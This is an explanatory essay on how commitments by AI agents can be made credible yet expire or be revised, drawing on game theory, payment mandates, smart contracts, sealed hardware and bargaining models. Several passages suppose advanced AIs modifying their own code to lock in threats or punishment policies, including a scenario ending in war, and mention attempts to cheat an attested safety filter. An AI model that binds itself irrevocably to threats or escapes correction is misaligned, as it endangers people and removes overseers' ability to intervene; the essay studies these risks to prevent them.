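# Designing commitments for AI agents that expire or can be revised safely

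## What a binding commitment is and why it might need an end

A commitment is a restriction an agent places on its own future choices. The agent may be a person, a company, a state, or an AI system acting for one of them. The restriction may be a contract, a piece of code, an order to a delegate, or a change in how the agent makes decisions. Some commitments are threats and some are promises. *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on someone who acts against one's wishes. A promise is a pledge to reward someone who goes along with them.

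The counterparty is any other agent whose behaviour the committing agent hopes to influence. Credibility is the degree to which others believe that the agent will carry out the commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as bound when going back on its word has become impossible or would leave it much worse off. This creates a danger of lock-in, where an agent must keep a commitment even after it has become clear that the commitment was a mistake.

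### Why it can pay to have fewer options

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In Chicken, a standard example, two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other. Each can yield by swerving or hold firm by driving on. The numbers below, called payoffs, measure how good each outcome is for each driver.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
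| **A yields** | A: slightly below 0; B: slightly below 0 | A: −1; B: 0 |
| **A holds firm** | A: 0; B: −1 | A: −10; B: −10 |

If A expects B to yield, A does best by holding firm, because 0 beats a number slightly below 0. If A expects B to hold firm, A does best by yielding, because −1 beats −10. The same is true of B, so there are two stable outcomes, one in which A gets its way and one in which B does. The payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

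Now suppose that A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A can no longer swerve, so only the bottom row of the table remains. B must choose between −1 and −10 and yields, so A wins by giving up an option. According to Collins in *Strategic moves and commitment*, this works only if the other player can observe the move and the move is irreversible. If B is looking the other way, the missing wheel only makes a crash more likely. If A has a spare wheel under the seat and B knows it, B can drive on and wait for A to use it.

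B can have reason to yield without being certain that A is stuck. If each driver loses 0.1 when both yield, B should yield whenever the chance of A driving straight on is above 1 in 91. The worse the crash, the less credible a commitment needs to be. A can make the same calculation about B, so each driver has a reason to throw out the wheel first, and this pressure to commit early is itself a problem.

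The economist Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of self-binding as a bargaining tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet changes his incentives, so he isn't bluffing when he says he won't pay more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

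### Promises that are tempting to break

The same power makes some kinds of cooperation possible. A firm might want to sell a secret formula for 60 to a buyer who would gain 100 from it. The buyer won't pay without first checking that the formula works, but once the buyer has read it, there is no longer any reason to pay. The firm expects this and doesn't show the formula, so a sale that would have left the buyer 40 better off never happens.

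Economists would say that the buyer's interests differ ex ante (judged before the relevant facts are known or acts are done) and ex post (judged afterwards). Ex ante, the buyer would accept a binding rule of "pay for it or forget it", since 40 is better than nothing. Ex post, the buyer has the formula and would rather keep it for free and get the whole 100. The promise is therefore worth making only if the buyer cannot break it later.

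Software, unlike a person, can forget on demand. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses a buyer's agent that inspects a secret inside sealed hardware and loses all memory of it if the buyer declines to pay. This guarantee would let the sale go ahead. Hammond and colleagues use a similar case, an AI system that commits to erasing private information, to show why people will want to build agents that can bind themselves. They call this ability "dual-use" because an agent that can make a believable promise can often also make a believable threat.

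### How software can bind itself

A promise that a language model makes in a chat does little to bind it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise? (2026)* looks at group conversations in which people try to release an agent from a promise or to reinstate one. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Nearly all the models took up a promise again because a bystander told them to. *Empty Commitments (2026)* deals with a more basic failure, in which agents promise things they cannot deliver, such as a call back from a human colleague. Text alone cannot make an agent comply, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, so the binding has to come from outside the conversation.

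One way to make an agent's commitment credible is to publish the code that makes its decisions. A counterparty who can read the code and knows the agent is running it can work out what the agent will do before dealing with it. This works in small research games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games (2025)*, language models write Python programs that receive each other's source code before play begins. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory (2026)* supplies machine-checked proofs of the outcome for every pairing of eight such programs. But commercial AI agents make their choices with large neural networks, which nobody can read the way they can read a short program. For this reason, Leskelä doubts in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that mutual code-reading fits the way developers now build AI.

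Delegation has advanced further. Schelling noted that a negotiator can hold a position that the person they represent could not, if the negotiator's instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. Digital payment systems now produce something close to such instructions. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google introduced, a person signs a "mandate" that limits what a shopping agent may buy and spend. The merchant must check the signature and test the purchase against every applicable limit. The specification also recommends that a mandate for an agent acting alone expire as soon as the task allows. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for online authentication, announced that it would develop common standards from AP2 and a similar Mastercard system. *Mandato (2026)* applies the idea to an agent's other tools, with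 a gateway that blocks any action outside the signed mandate and keeps a tamper-evident log.

A mandate gives the merchant good evidence of what the person signed. *Get In, Decide, Prove (2026)* points out that it does not establish that the signed purchase matched what the person had asked for. It also has no effect where merchants have not adopted the system. A mandate is a weak bargaining device too, because it binds the agent but not the person. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present a new mandate until the merchant has rejected the last one, but after a rejection the person can sign a more generous one. Unlike Schelling's seller, a merchant who knows this has some reason to hold out.

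A smart contract can bind the person as well. It is a program on a blockchain, which is a ledger maintained by many independent computers. The contract can hold money that neither side can withdraw except on the coded terms, and the counterparty can read those terms and see the deposit. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues) describes blockchain commitments that already coordinate algorithmic agents, with several million to billions of dollars at stake.

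However, the guarantee covers only what happens on the ledger. A smart contract can release a payment, but it cannot verify on its own whether anyone booked the hotel. The ledger also reveals little about the other party. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries launched in January 2026 to help agents judge strangers. By mid-May, the registries had more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum had a valid registration file and a working service address, and the highest share on any of the three blockchains studied was 15%. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was under six cents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reasonably concludes that blockchains make specific claims auditable but do not make trust unnecessary.

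Sealed hardware addresses a different doubt, whether an agent is running the code its owner has published. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program inside. Cloud companies already rent out such hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used Amazon's version to run a chat agent behind a public safety filter. The check caught all 210 of their attempts to cheat by editing the filter, corrupting the attestation or changing the agent's reply. The sealed agent was about a third slower on average, and its server cost roughly 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could do the job.

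*The Proxy Knows Too Much (2026)* points out that an attestation of this kind identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good, and that the counterparty needs audited source code to compare with the attestation. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)*, A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, also had no standard place to attach an attestation.

Ciliberto and colleagues combine several of these methods. In their scheme, an agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which both parties inspect before signing, and every action must come with a mathematical proof that it respects the contract. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model that both sides chose at the start. The Airlock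 holds a further €300 as the agency's fee. It pays the fee when the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa, and it refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out. If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks a qualifying rating, the booking fails because no valid proof exists.

A more ambitious version has not been built. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. The chips' owner could commit them to a set of rules that could not be revoked for a fixed time, and other companies or states could verify the commitment.

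### The design problem

A commitment that is easy to leave persuades nobody. Schelling noticed this weakness in his own example of a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party should accept, since it would get nothing from a sale at that price. The buyer and seller are then bargaining as they were before the bet.

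A commitment that nobody can leave stays in force even when it turns out to be a mistake. Suppose that A has thrown out the steering wheel and then sees that B's steering has failed. With a wheel, A would swerve and get −1, but without one A crashes and gets −10. Strong enforcement does not help here, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that it cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms.

Hammond and colleagues give two military cases. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Once triggered, there would have been little chance to call it off. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but trusted it instead. The second case suggests that an exit does little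 good if the people in charge of it do not use it. There is also pressure to have no exit at all, because a threat may be believable only to the extent that no human can stop it.

An agent should not be released from every commitment it comes to regret. The buyer who has read the secret formula wants to escape the promise to pay, but that is the temptation the promise was meant to defeat. The driver who sees that the other car cannot turn also wants to escape a commitment, and has learned something that makes it pointless. A good exit would release the driver and hold the buyer, but a counterparty may find it hard to tell the two apart, and an agent that is merely tempted has an incentive to claim that it has learned something new.

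There are six main ways to end or change a commitment, and they deal with this difficulty differently:

- A fixed end date stops the commitment from binding at a time that everyone knows from the start.
- An end date chosen later lets the agent commit now and decide afterwards when the commitment will stop.
- Revision after a discovery lets the agent change its commitment when it comes to conceive of a possibility that it had not considered at all.
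- A waiting period, like the timelocks in some smart contracts, leaves a stretch of time in which the agent can still withdraw a commitment that it has published.
- A paid exit releases one party in return for a payment, whether or not the other party consents.
- Renegotiation replaces the commitment with a new one when all the parties agree.

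## Why agents may commit too early

Each driver in Chicken has a reason to throw out the steering wheel first, so neither has long to consider whether it is a good idea. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before the others, so all of them commit with too little thought. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could fall into such races, with disastrous results.

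### How the race starts

The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Kokotajlo calls them "consequentialists" in the narrow sense that they do not care how their present options came about, and bluntly describes them as both bullies and cowards. Such an agent yields to a credible threat if it expects resisting to be worse, whether or not the threat is fair. By the same reasoning, it will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.

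Concern for reputation usually discourages agents from giving in to threats. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if doing so will invite more bullying later. But yielding once can be the better choice when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough.

Among agents like these, whoever commits first can set the terms, because everyone who learns of the commitment adapts to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit soon, even though more thought would produce a better commitment. All of them would benefit if they all thought for longer, but an agent that waits alone may find that another has already committed. So they commit sooner than they would if they could agree on when to do it. Kokotajlo uses this argument to answer the objection that an advanced AI would surely see the danger. The AI might see it and still commit early, when it is less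 wise than it will later be.

"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not the order in which they act. Suppose that A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard of it. A's commitment had no influence on B, and the two commitments may clash. But if B reads A's code on Sunday and works out what A will do, A's commitment shapes B's choice before A makes that commitment.

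Oddly, the better-informed agent does worse, because B understands A and adapts to it, while A knows nothing about B and has nothing to adapt to. An agent that expects this has a reason not to think about the others until it has committed. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of knowledge, and Kokotajlo compares becoming one to making many such commitments at once.

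Kokotajlo doubts that there is much comfort in the fact that people's threats seldom end in disaster. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not bind herself to do it, but an AI might bind itself to something just as foolish by changing its code. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and so have less reason to avoid making threats. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify far more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he does not say that they are the default outcome.

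### When two commitments clash

A race can end badly even if nobody is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later the two AIs meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

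Two agents can fail to agree because they have committed to different reasonable standards of fairness. Suppose that A and B must divide 12 units of a resource and get nothing without an agreement. A can use all 12 units, but B can use only 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 8, B demands 6, and each thinks the other is demanding too much. Both would do better with a split of 7 and 5 than with nothing, but their commitments prevent them from accepting it.

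Agents can also clash because they cannot see each other's commitments in time. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both can lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120%. Sealed hardware could prove to each AI that the other's commitment is real, but by then neither could withdraw its own.

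DiGiovanni objects to the obvious remedy, making demands revocable, because an agent known to withdraw when demands clash invites higher demands. For example, each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If B knows that A will back down, B can lock in 60%, or even 80%, without risking a conflict. A may foresee this and keep its demand unconditional, and B can reason the same way about A. Choosing whether to make a demand revocable is then another game of Chicken, in which offering to revoke is equivalent to swerving.

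Economists had already found that easy withdrawal does not remove the danger. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a 1982 study by Crawford in which each bargainer privately knows how much they would lose by backing down. When that loss is unlikely to be large, every equilibrium (a stable pattern of play) includes some chance of disagreement.

A simplified example suggests why. Two agents will split $10 equally unless one of them is committed to more. Each can try to commit to $6. An attempt has a 10% chance of sticking, and otherwise the agent can back down for free. If only one attempt sticks, that agent gets $6 and the other gets $4. If both stick, neither gets anything.

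| | Other agent doesn't try | Other agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Average from not trying** | $5.00 | $4.90 |
| **Average from trying** | $5.10 | $4.95 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If every attempt were certain to stick, an agent whose counterpart was trying would get nothing by trying too and $4 by holding back. But because withdrawal is easy, the two clash only 1 time in 100, so neither has a reason to hold back.

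### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long written about decision theory, replies that only foolish agents get caught in commitment races. Suppose that he and another player can divide $10 if they agree on how, and he considers $5 each to be fair. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the other player would get $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so at slightly less than 5/6 they would do better to ask for the fair share.

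The same reasoning gives a probability just below 5/9 for a $9 demand. A player who follows this rule averages about $3.33 against the $6 demand, whereas always refusing would earn nothing. The rule depends only on the size of the demand, so it doesn't matter how early the other player committed.

The loss can be small. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver loses 10 in a crash and 0.1 if both swerve. If B sees that A has no steering wheel, B needs to drive straight only slightly more than 1% of the time to make A's expected loss greater than if both had swerved.

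Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends this kind of rule for threats in general, and discussion of the post raised two difficulties. The first is that an agent that wants its demands met has a reason to act like a boulder rolling into the road. A sensible driver swerves for a boulder because boulders don't respond to incentives. The agent might imitate one by sending a delegate with no authority to discuss terms. Samin would refuse to yield to a boulder that somebody had created to influence the driver. That seems right in principle, but the driver has to be able to tell where the boulder came from.

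The other difficulty is that people can make a second offer. A player could demand $9, get it just under 5/9 of the time, and propose an equal split after each refusal, for an average of about $7.20. The responder can prevent this by treating every refusal as final, but would then turn away someone who made a poor first offer in good faith and has since learned that the deal is worth more. One participant in the discussion could not find a rule that allowed honest second offers without being exploitable, because honest and exploitative offers can look the same to the responder.

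Yudkowsky's rule also deters only counterparties that take it into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a counterparty may have committed before knowing the rule. The responder does not adjust its idea of fairness to suit the counterparty, because that would make it exploitable. The counterparty can use the same logic to fix a high demand without looking at the responder's policy. The deal then fails about one time in six when the demand is $6 and four times in nine when it is $9.

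Such a demand may make sense at the time the counterparty makes it. Suppose the counterparty expects one in ten of the agents it meets to accept anything, and the rest to follow Yudkowsky's rule. A demand for $9 then brings in an average of about 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = $5.40, more than the $5 from a fair demand. To remove that gain, the agents following the rule would have to accept the $9 demand only about 51% of the time rather than 56%, and they lose money on every extra refusal. An agent that is wrong about how many others will yield could take this gamble and end up in a conflict that everyone later regrets. DiGiovanni does not expect extreme demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept fair ones, but sees no guarantee that every powerful AI will reason this way.

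DiGiovanni accepts that an agent might repair an oversight, such as never having considered another standard of fairness, by doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have committed to. This would not help if both agents were deliberately ignoring each other's demands to protect their bargaining power, because they would still be playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory and has worked on this problem on and off since 2009, doubts that anyone knows a general solution. Yudkowsky has explained what he would do in one game, but Dai does not know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to resolve. Yudkowsky's rule is best understood as an example of how a solution should behave, because it makes unfair demands unprofitable without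 refusing all of them.

### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, challenges the claim that agents have to rush. The post considers agents that learn about each other by running simulations. Such an agent needs to commit before it looks at the others' commitments, but it can choose when to look, so it could think for as long as it liked and settle on a careful demand. The only other limit is that it must not use so much computing power that no other agent can simulate it.

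Careful demands might still overlap slightly, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the size of the overlap. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's penalty shrinks the other's share, which increases the other's penalty in turn, until both settle at 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

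The further penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% against an agent that demanded only 30%, and still get 49% against one that demanded 51%.

The scheme works less well when mistakes are large. If the two AIs that each demanded 60% used the same formula, they would each get 20% and destroy the remaining 60%. The post answers that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands accurately, but this assumes away much of the problem.

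Four days after publishing the post, its author added a note about another weakness, a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent planning to stand firm would be tempted to make an exception for anyone who had committed irrevocably before knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because it rewards only agents that could not have been counting on it. But if agents add the exception, those that commit without thinking about others gain an advantage, and the race to commit begins again. The author still thinks the penalties might stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

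Agents that meet in the same market also have less control over what they learn, because a counterparty can send proof of its commitment without being asked. The recipient could refuse to read the proof, but then it would not know to yield to a counterparty that really could not back down.

### What a revisable commitment has to do

Suppose B has irrevocably demanded $6 out of $10. A has also demanded $6, but can still revise its demand. A's policy determines both how much they lose from the clash and whether B gains from committing.

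| A's policy when the demands clash | B's average | A's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Always accept the remaining $4 | $6 | $4 | $0 |
| Accept the remaining $4 with probability 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |

If A never revises, B gains nothing by being stubborn, but the whole $10 is lost. If A always accepts what is left, nothing is lost, but B gets $1 more than an equal split for refusing to move. Always accepting is A's best policy once the demands have clashed, but it gives B a reason to demand more beforehand. A good revision rule has to reduce the losses from hasty commitments without leaving an agent that refuses to revise better off than if it had made a moderate demand. The third policy barely meets this condition, and a slightly lower probability of accepting would give B a reason to prefer the equal split.

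A must also not demand more just because it has a safety net. DiGiovanni notes that a counterparty may refuse to join a scheme that makes conflict less harmful because it expects the other side to respond by demanding more. This matters for tentative periods, in which agents can withdraw published commitments, and for safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that none is worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

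A's rule for revising its commitment can discourage B from making an excessive demand if B learns the rule before committing. If B learns it only afterwards, B's demand is already fixed, though the rule can still limit the damage.

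## Commitments with a fixed end date

The simplest scheme is to announce in advance the date on which a commitment stops binding. Nobody has to judge whether circumstances have changed, so the agent gains nothing by pretending that they have. The date also limits the loss from a mistake. A ten-week commitment that loses 4 units a week once it has gone wrong can lose at most 40.

The counterparty can use the end date too, by refusing to yield because the commitment will soon expire. A known end date can also undo cooperation that depends on future dealings, starting with the last round and working backwards.

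### How long a commitment should last

A constructed example shows how these pressures trade off. Suppose that a commitment earns b per period while it is right and costs c per period once it has become wrong. It turns wrong at rate r, so the chance that it is still right after t periods is exp(−rt). The agent cannot leave early. Over a term of length T, the expected value of the commitment is

(b + c)(1 − exp(−rT))/r − cT.

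Suppose a commitment lasts T periods, and the agent gains b in each period while the commitment is still right and loses c in each period after it becomes wrong. If it becomes wrong at a constant rate r, the expected number of periods in which it is right is (1 − exp(−rT))/r. The expected value of the commitment is then (b + c)(1 − exp(−rT))/r − cT, which is highest when T = ln(1 + b/c)/r.

With b = 1, c = 4 and r = 0.1, the commitment stays right for ten periods on average, but the best length is only about 2.2 periods. By then there is a 20% chance that it has gone wrong, so the expected loss from extending it (0.2 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1).

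| Length in periods | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2.2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 4.6 | about 0 |
| 6 | −1.44 |
| 10 | −8.39 |

The analysis so far assumes that the counterparty yields. Suppose that yielding would cost it 8, while holding out costs it 2 per period until the commitment ends. It will wait out any commitment shorter than 4 periods. The agent has to accept a longer term than it would like, but the commitment is still worth making. If yielding would cost the counterparty 12, it will wait out any commitment shorter than 6 periods. The agent should make no commitment in that case, because any term long enough to make the counterparty yield would lose money on average.

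The best length depends heavily on how fast commitments go bad and how much is lost when they do. If r doubles to 0.2, the best length falls to 1.1 periods and the expected value reaches zero at 2.3, so even the 4-period term is no longer worth making. If r stays at 0.1 but a mistake loses only as much as a success gains, the best length is 6.9 periods, and the agent can commit for nearly 16 before the expected value turns negative.

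The counterparty cares about the time remaining, not the original term. Someone who first encounters a four-period commitment after three periods has only one period to wait. A commitment meant to influence a series of counterparties therefore stops working before it expires.

### How cooperation unravels

Suppose two companies' AI agents can share data in each of ten rounds. If both share, each gets 2. If only one shares, it gets −3 and the other gets 4. If neither shares, both get 0. These payoffs come from *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) and form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets more by withholding, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both share than if they both withhold.

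Neither agent can be punished after round 10, so both withhold in that round. Both can predict that this will happen whatever they do in round 9, so nothing deters them from withholding in round 9 either. The same argument applies to round 8 and each earlier round, so both agents withhold from the start and each ends up with 0 instead of 20.

A binding commitment can stop this unravelling. Suppose A's code makes it share in round 1 and afterwards copy whatever B did in the round before. B's best plan is to share nine times and withhold in round 10, for a total of 22. A still gets 15, because it loses out only in the last round. If B began withholding in round 9, A would withhold in round 10 and B would get only 20. The unravelling goes no further because A's code keeps it from withholding early, even if A foresees that B will withhold in round 10.

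Cooperation can also survive without binding code if the last rounds have more than one plausible outcome. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game can support almost any average outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round, so each has something to lose at the end. A Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition because its only equilibrium is for both players to withhold.

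Suppose the two agents also have to choose a file format in an eleventh round. They get 3 each if both choose the new format, 0 each if both choose the old one, and −1 each if they choose differently. If each agent expects the other to choose a particular format, neither gains by choosing differently. The agents can therefore plan to use the new format if nobody has withheld data and the old one otherwise. An agent that withheld data in round 10 would gain 2 but lose 3 in round 11, so sharing can last through all ten rounds.

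This threat is weak because both agents would still prefer 3 to 0 after a betrayal. If they can talk, they may agree to forgive the betrayal. An agent that expects forgiveness has no reason to share in round 10, and the unravelling starts again. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate.

Another remedy is to make the end random. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and one betrayal ends the sharing for good. Continued sharing is then worth 2/(1 − p) on average, while betrayal is worth 4, so sharing can last if p is at least 1/2. If betrayal were worth 5, p would have to be at least 0.6.

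Cooperation can unravel even when the end date is uncertain. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, the chance of another round starts high and falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Cooperation is possible when the payoff from betrayal is 4, but when it is 5, the chance of another round eventually becomes too low to deter betrayal. Cooperation then unravels backwards from that point, even though the game has no fixed last round. Adding a latest possible date to a random end would also make cooperation unravel, because everyone would know which round had to be the last.

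A random end date also makes the commitment less valuable to the agent. In the earlier example with b = 1, c = 4 and r = 0.1, suppose the commitment is equally likely to end at every moment instead of ending on a set date. The best average length is then about 1.2 periods, and the commitment is worth 0.56 instead of 1.07. Any average length above 2.5 periods makes the commitment's value negative, because some commitments continue long after they have gone wrong.

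### Bargaining against the clock

In bargaining, a temporary commitment can win only a limited amount because the other side can wait for it to expire. Suppose that A and B can divide $100, that money loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, and that they will split equally if A's commitment lapses without a deal. If the commitment lasts one round, B can wait and get $50 in the next round, which is worth $45 now. A can therefore demand up to $55, and B will wait if A demands more.

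| Rounds A's commitment lasts | Most A can demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | $55 |
| 5 | $70 |
| 10 | $83 |
| Forever | nearly $100 |

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, gave a fuller analysis of commitments that last one round. Two players take turns making offers. Before each round, either player can pay a small cost to commit to rejecting anything below a chosen share. The players agree immediately, and the one who responds to the first offer does better. The proposer doesn't need to commit because it can adjust its offer to the responder's demand. The responder demands as much as it can without making the proposer prefer to wait.

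The advantage is modest. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost of committing shrinks, a responder who discounts each round by 10% gets about 53% of the total, compared with about 47% without commitments.

That immediate agreement depends partly on there being only two players and a fixed order of offers. Miettinen reviews other cases in a chapter of *Bargaining* (2022, edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman). In one, a 2020 model by Miettinen and Vanberg, several parties bargain and a randomly chosen party makes each offer. The parties' commitments also last only one round. When everyone must agree, delay is unavoidable under a range of conditions, and it grows with the number of parties. Under majority rule, they agree immediately because a party that demands too much can be left out.

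A deadline on the negotiation itself can cause delay between just two players. In *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, Fershtman and Seidmann (1993) assumed that a player who rejects an offer can never accept a worse one. A representative might be bound in this way because it would struggle to explain to an employer why it turned down an offer and later settled for less. If the players are patient enough, they don't agree until the last period.

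*Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) includes a version with one seller and one buyer that makes the reason clear. The buyer makes every offer until the final round, when a fair lottery decides who makes the last offer. For example, suppose the two have $100 to divide, the value falls by 10% each round, and there is one round to go before the last.

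Without any commitment, the seller expects $50 from the final round, worth $45 now, so the buyer offers $45 and keeps $55. If the seller cannot accept less than it has already refused, rejecting $45 guarantees it at least $45 in the final round and still leaves it an even chance of getting the whole $100. That averages $72.50, or about $65 now, so the seller rejects the offer. The buyer would have to offer about $82 for the seller to accept. It does better to offer nothing and wait for the lottery, which is worth $45 to it now. The seller gets no more than it would have without the commitment, and the delay costs the buyer $10.

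Calabuig and colleagues also let the seller back down at a cost. If retreating costs 50 cents for every dollar conceded, the delay occurs only if the seller cannot lower its previous minimum by as much as two-thirds. A seller with more room to retreat gets an immediate deal on the same terms as a seller with no commitment. If there is a second buyer who values the goods highly enough, competition produces an immediate sale at a higher price, and the seller may earn more from a partly revocable commitment than from an unbreakable one. In *The optimal degree of commitment in a negotiation with a deadline* (2004), a player who can choose how firmly to commit picks an intermediate degree if the cost of firmness is low enough, and gets a better deal without delay.

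Leaving agreement to the last moment is also risky. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) adds random delays to players' offers. Players stall early and usually agree late, but sometimes they miss the deadline. Software agents that need time to verify each other's commitments could also leave agreement too late.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) studied bargaining with no deadline in which commitments wear off at random. Two negotiators can each commit to an offer, and a negotiator whose commitment has worn off can make a new one. In the model's equilibrium, they begin with incompatible commitments and wait until one wears off before reaching a deal. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster, and a negotiator who is more patient or whose commitments last longer gets a larger share.

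When two commitments clash, the loss from waiting for one to lapse depends on how long commitments last. If each has a constant chance of lapsing every period and lasts ten periods on average, the first will lapse after five periods on average. If each lasts two periods on average, the average wait is one period. Shorter commitments therefore reduce the loss from a clash, but they don't remove the reason to start one.

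Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Miettinen cites a 1988 study by Kiefer which found that American labour disputes were about equally likely to end at any time. Random decay would produce this pattern, whereas models based on private information predict that disputes become more likely to end as they go on. But Fenn and Rickman found that British health insurance claims did become more likely to settle over time. Laboratory bargainers also tend to agree in the last seconds before a deadline.

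### Deals that must outlast the uncertainty

A short term can defeat the purpose of a commitment. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but they can't make that deal once lightning has struck. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this argument to agreements made before an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

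Its main example concerns the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage that would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. The example assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. In base 10, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as getting 100 units for certain. A deal to share equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

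Each country would accept any split that gave it more than 100 units. That leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Chance that the leading side wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Waiting for better information therefore lowers the average surplus from a deal, even when the odds are already uneven. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning, which gives a deal now a surplus of about 8,410. If news will move that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability, the surplus after the news will average about 7,685.

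An early deal that expires too soon loses the same benefit. Suppose the two countries agree to share for ten years, but neither wins until year 12. The winner then owes the loser nothing. If the odds are still even when the deal ends and the countries don't renew it, each again faces a gamble worth 100 units.

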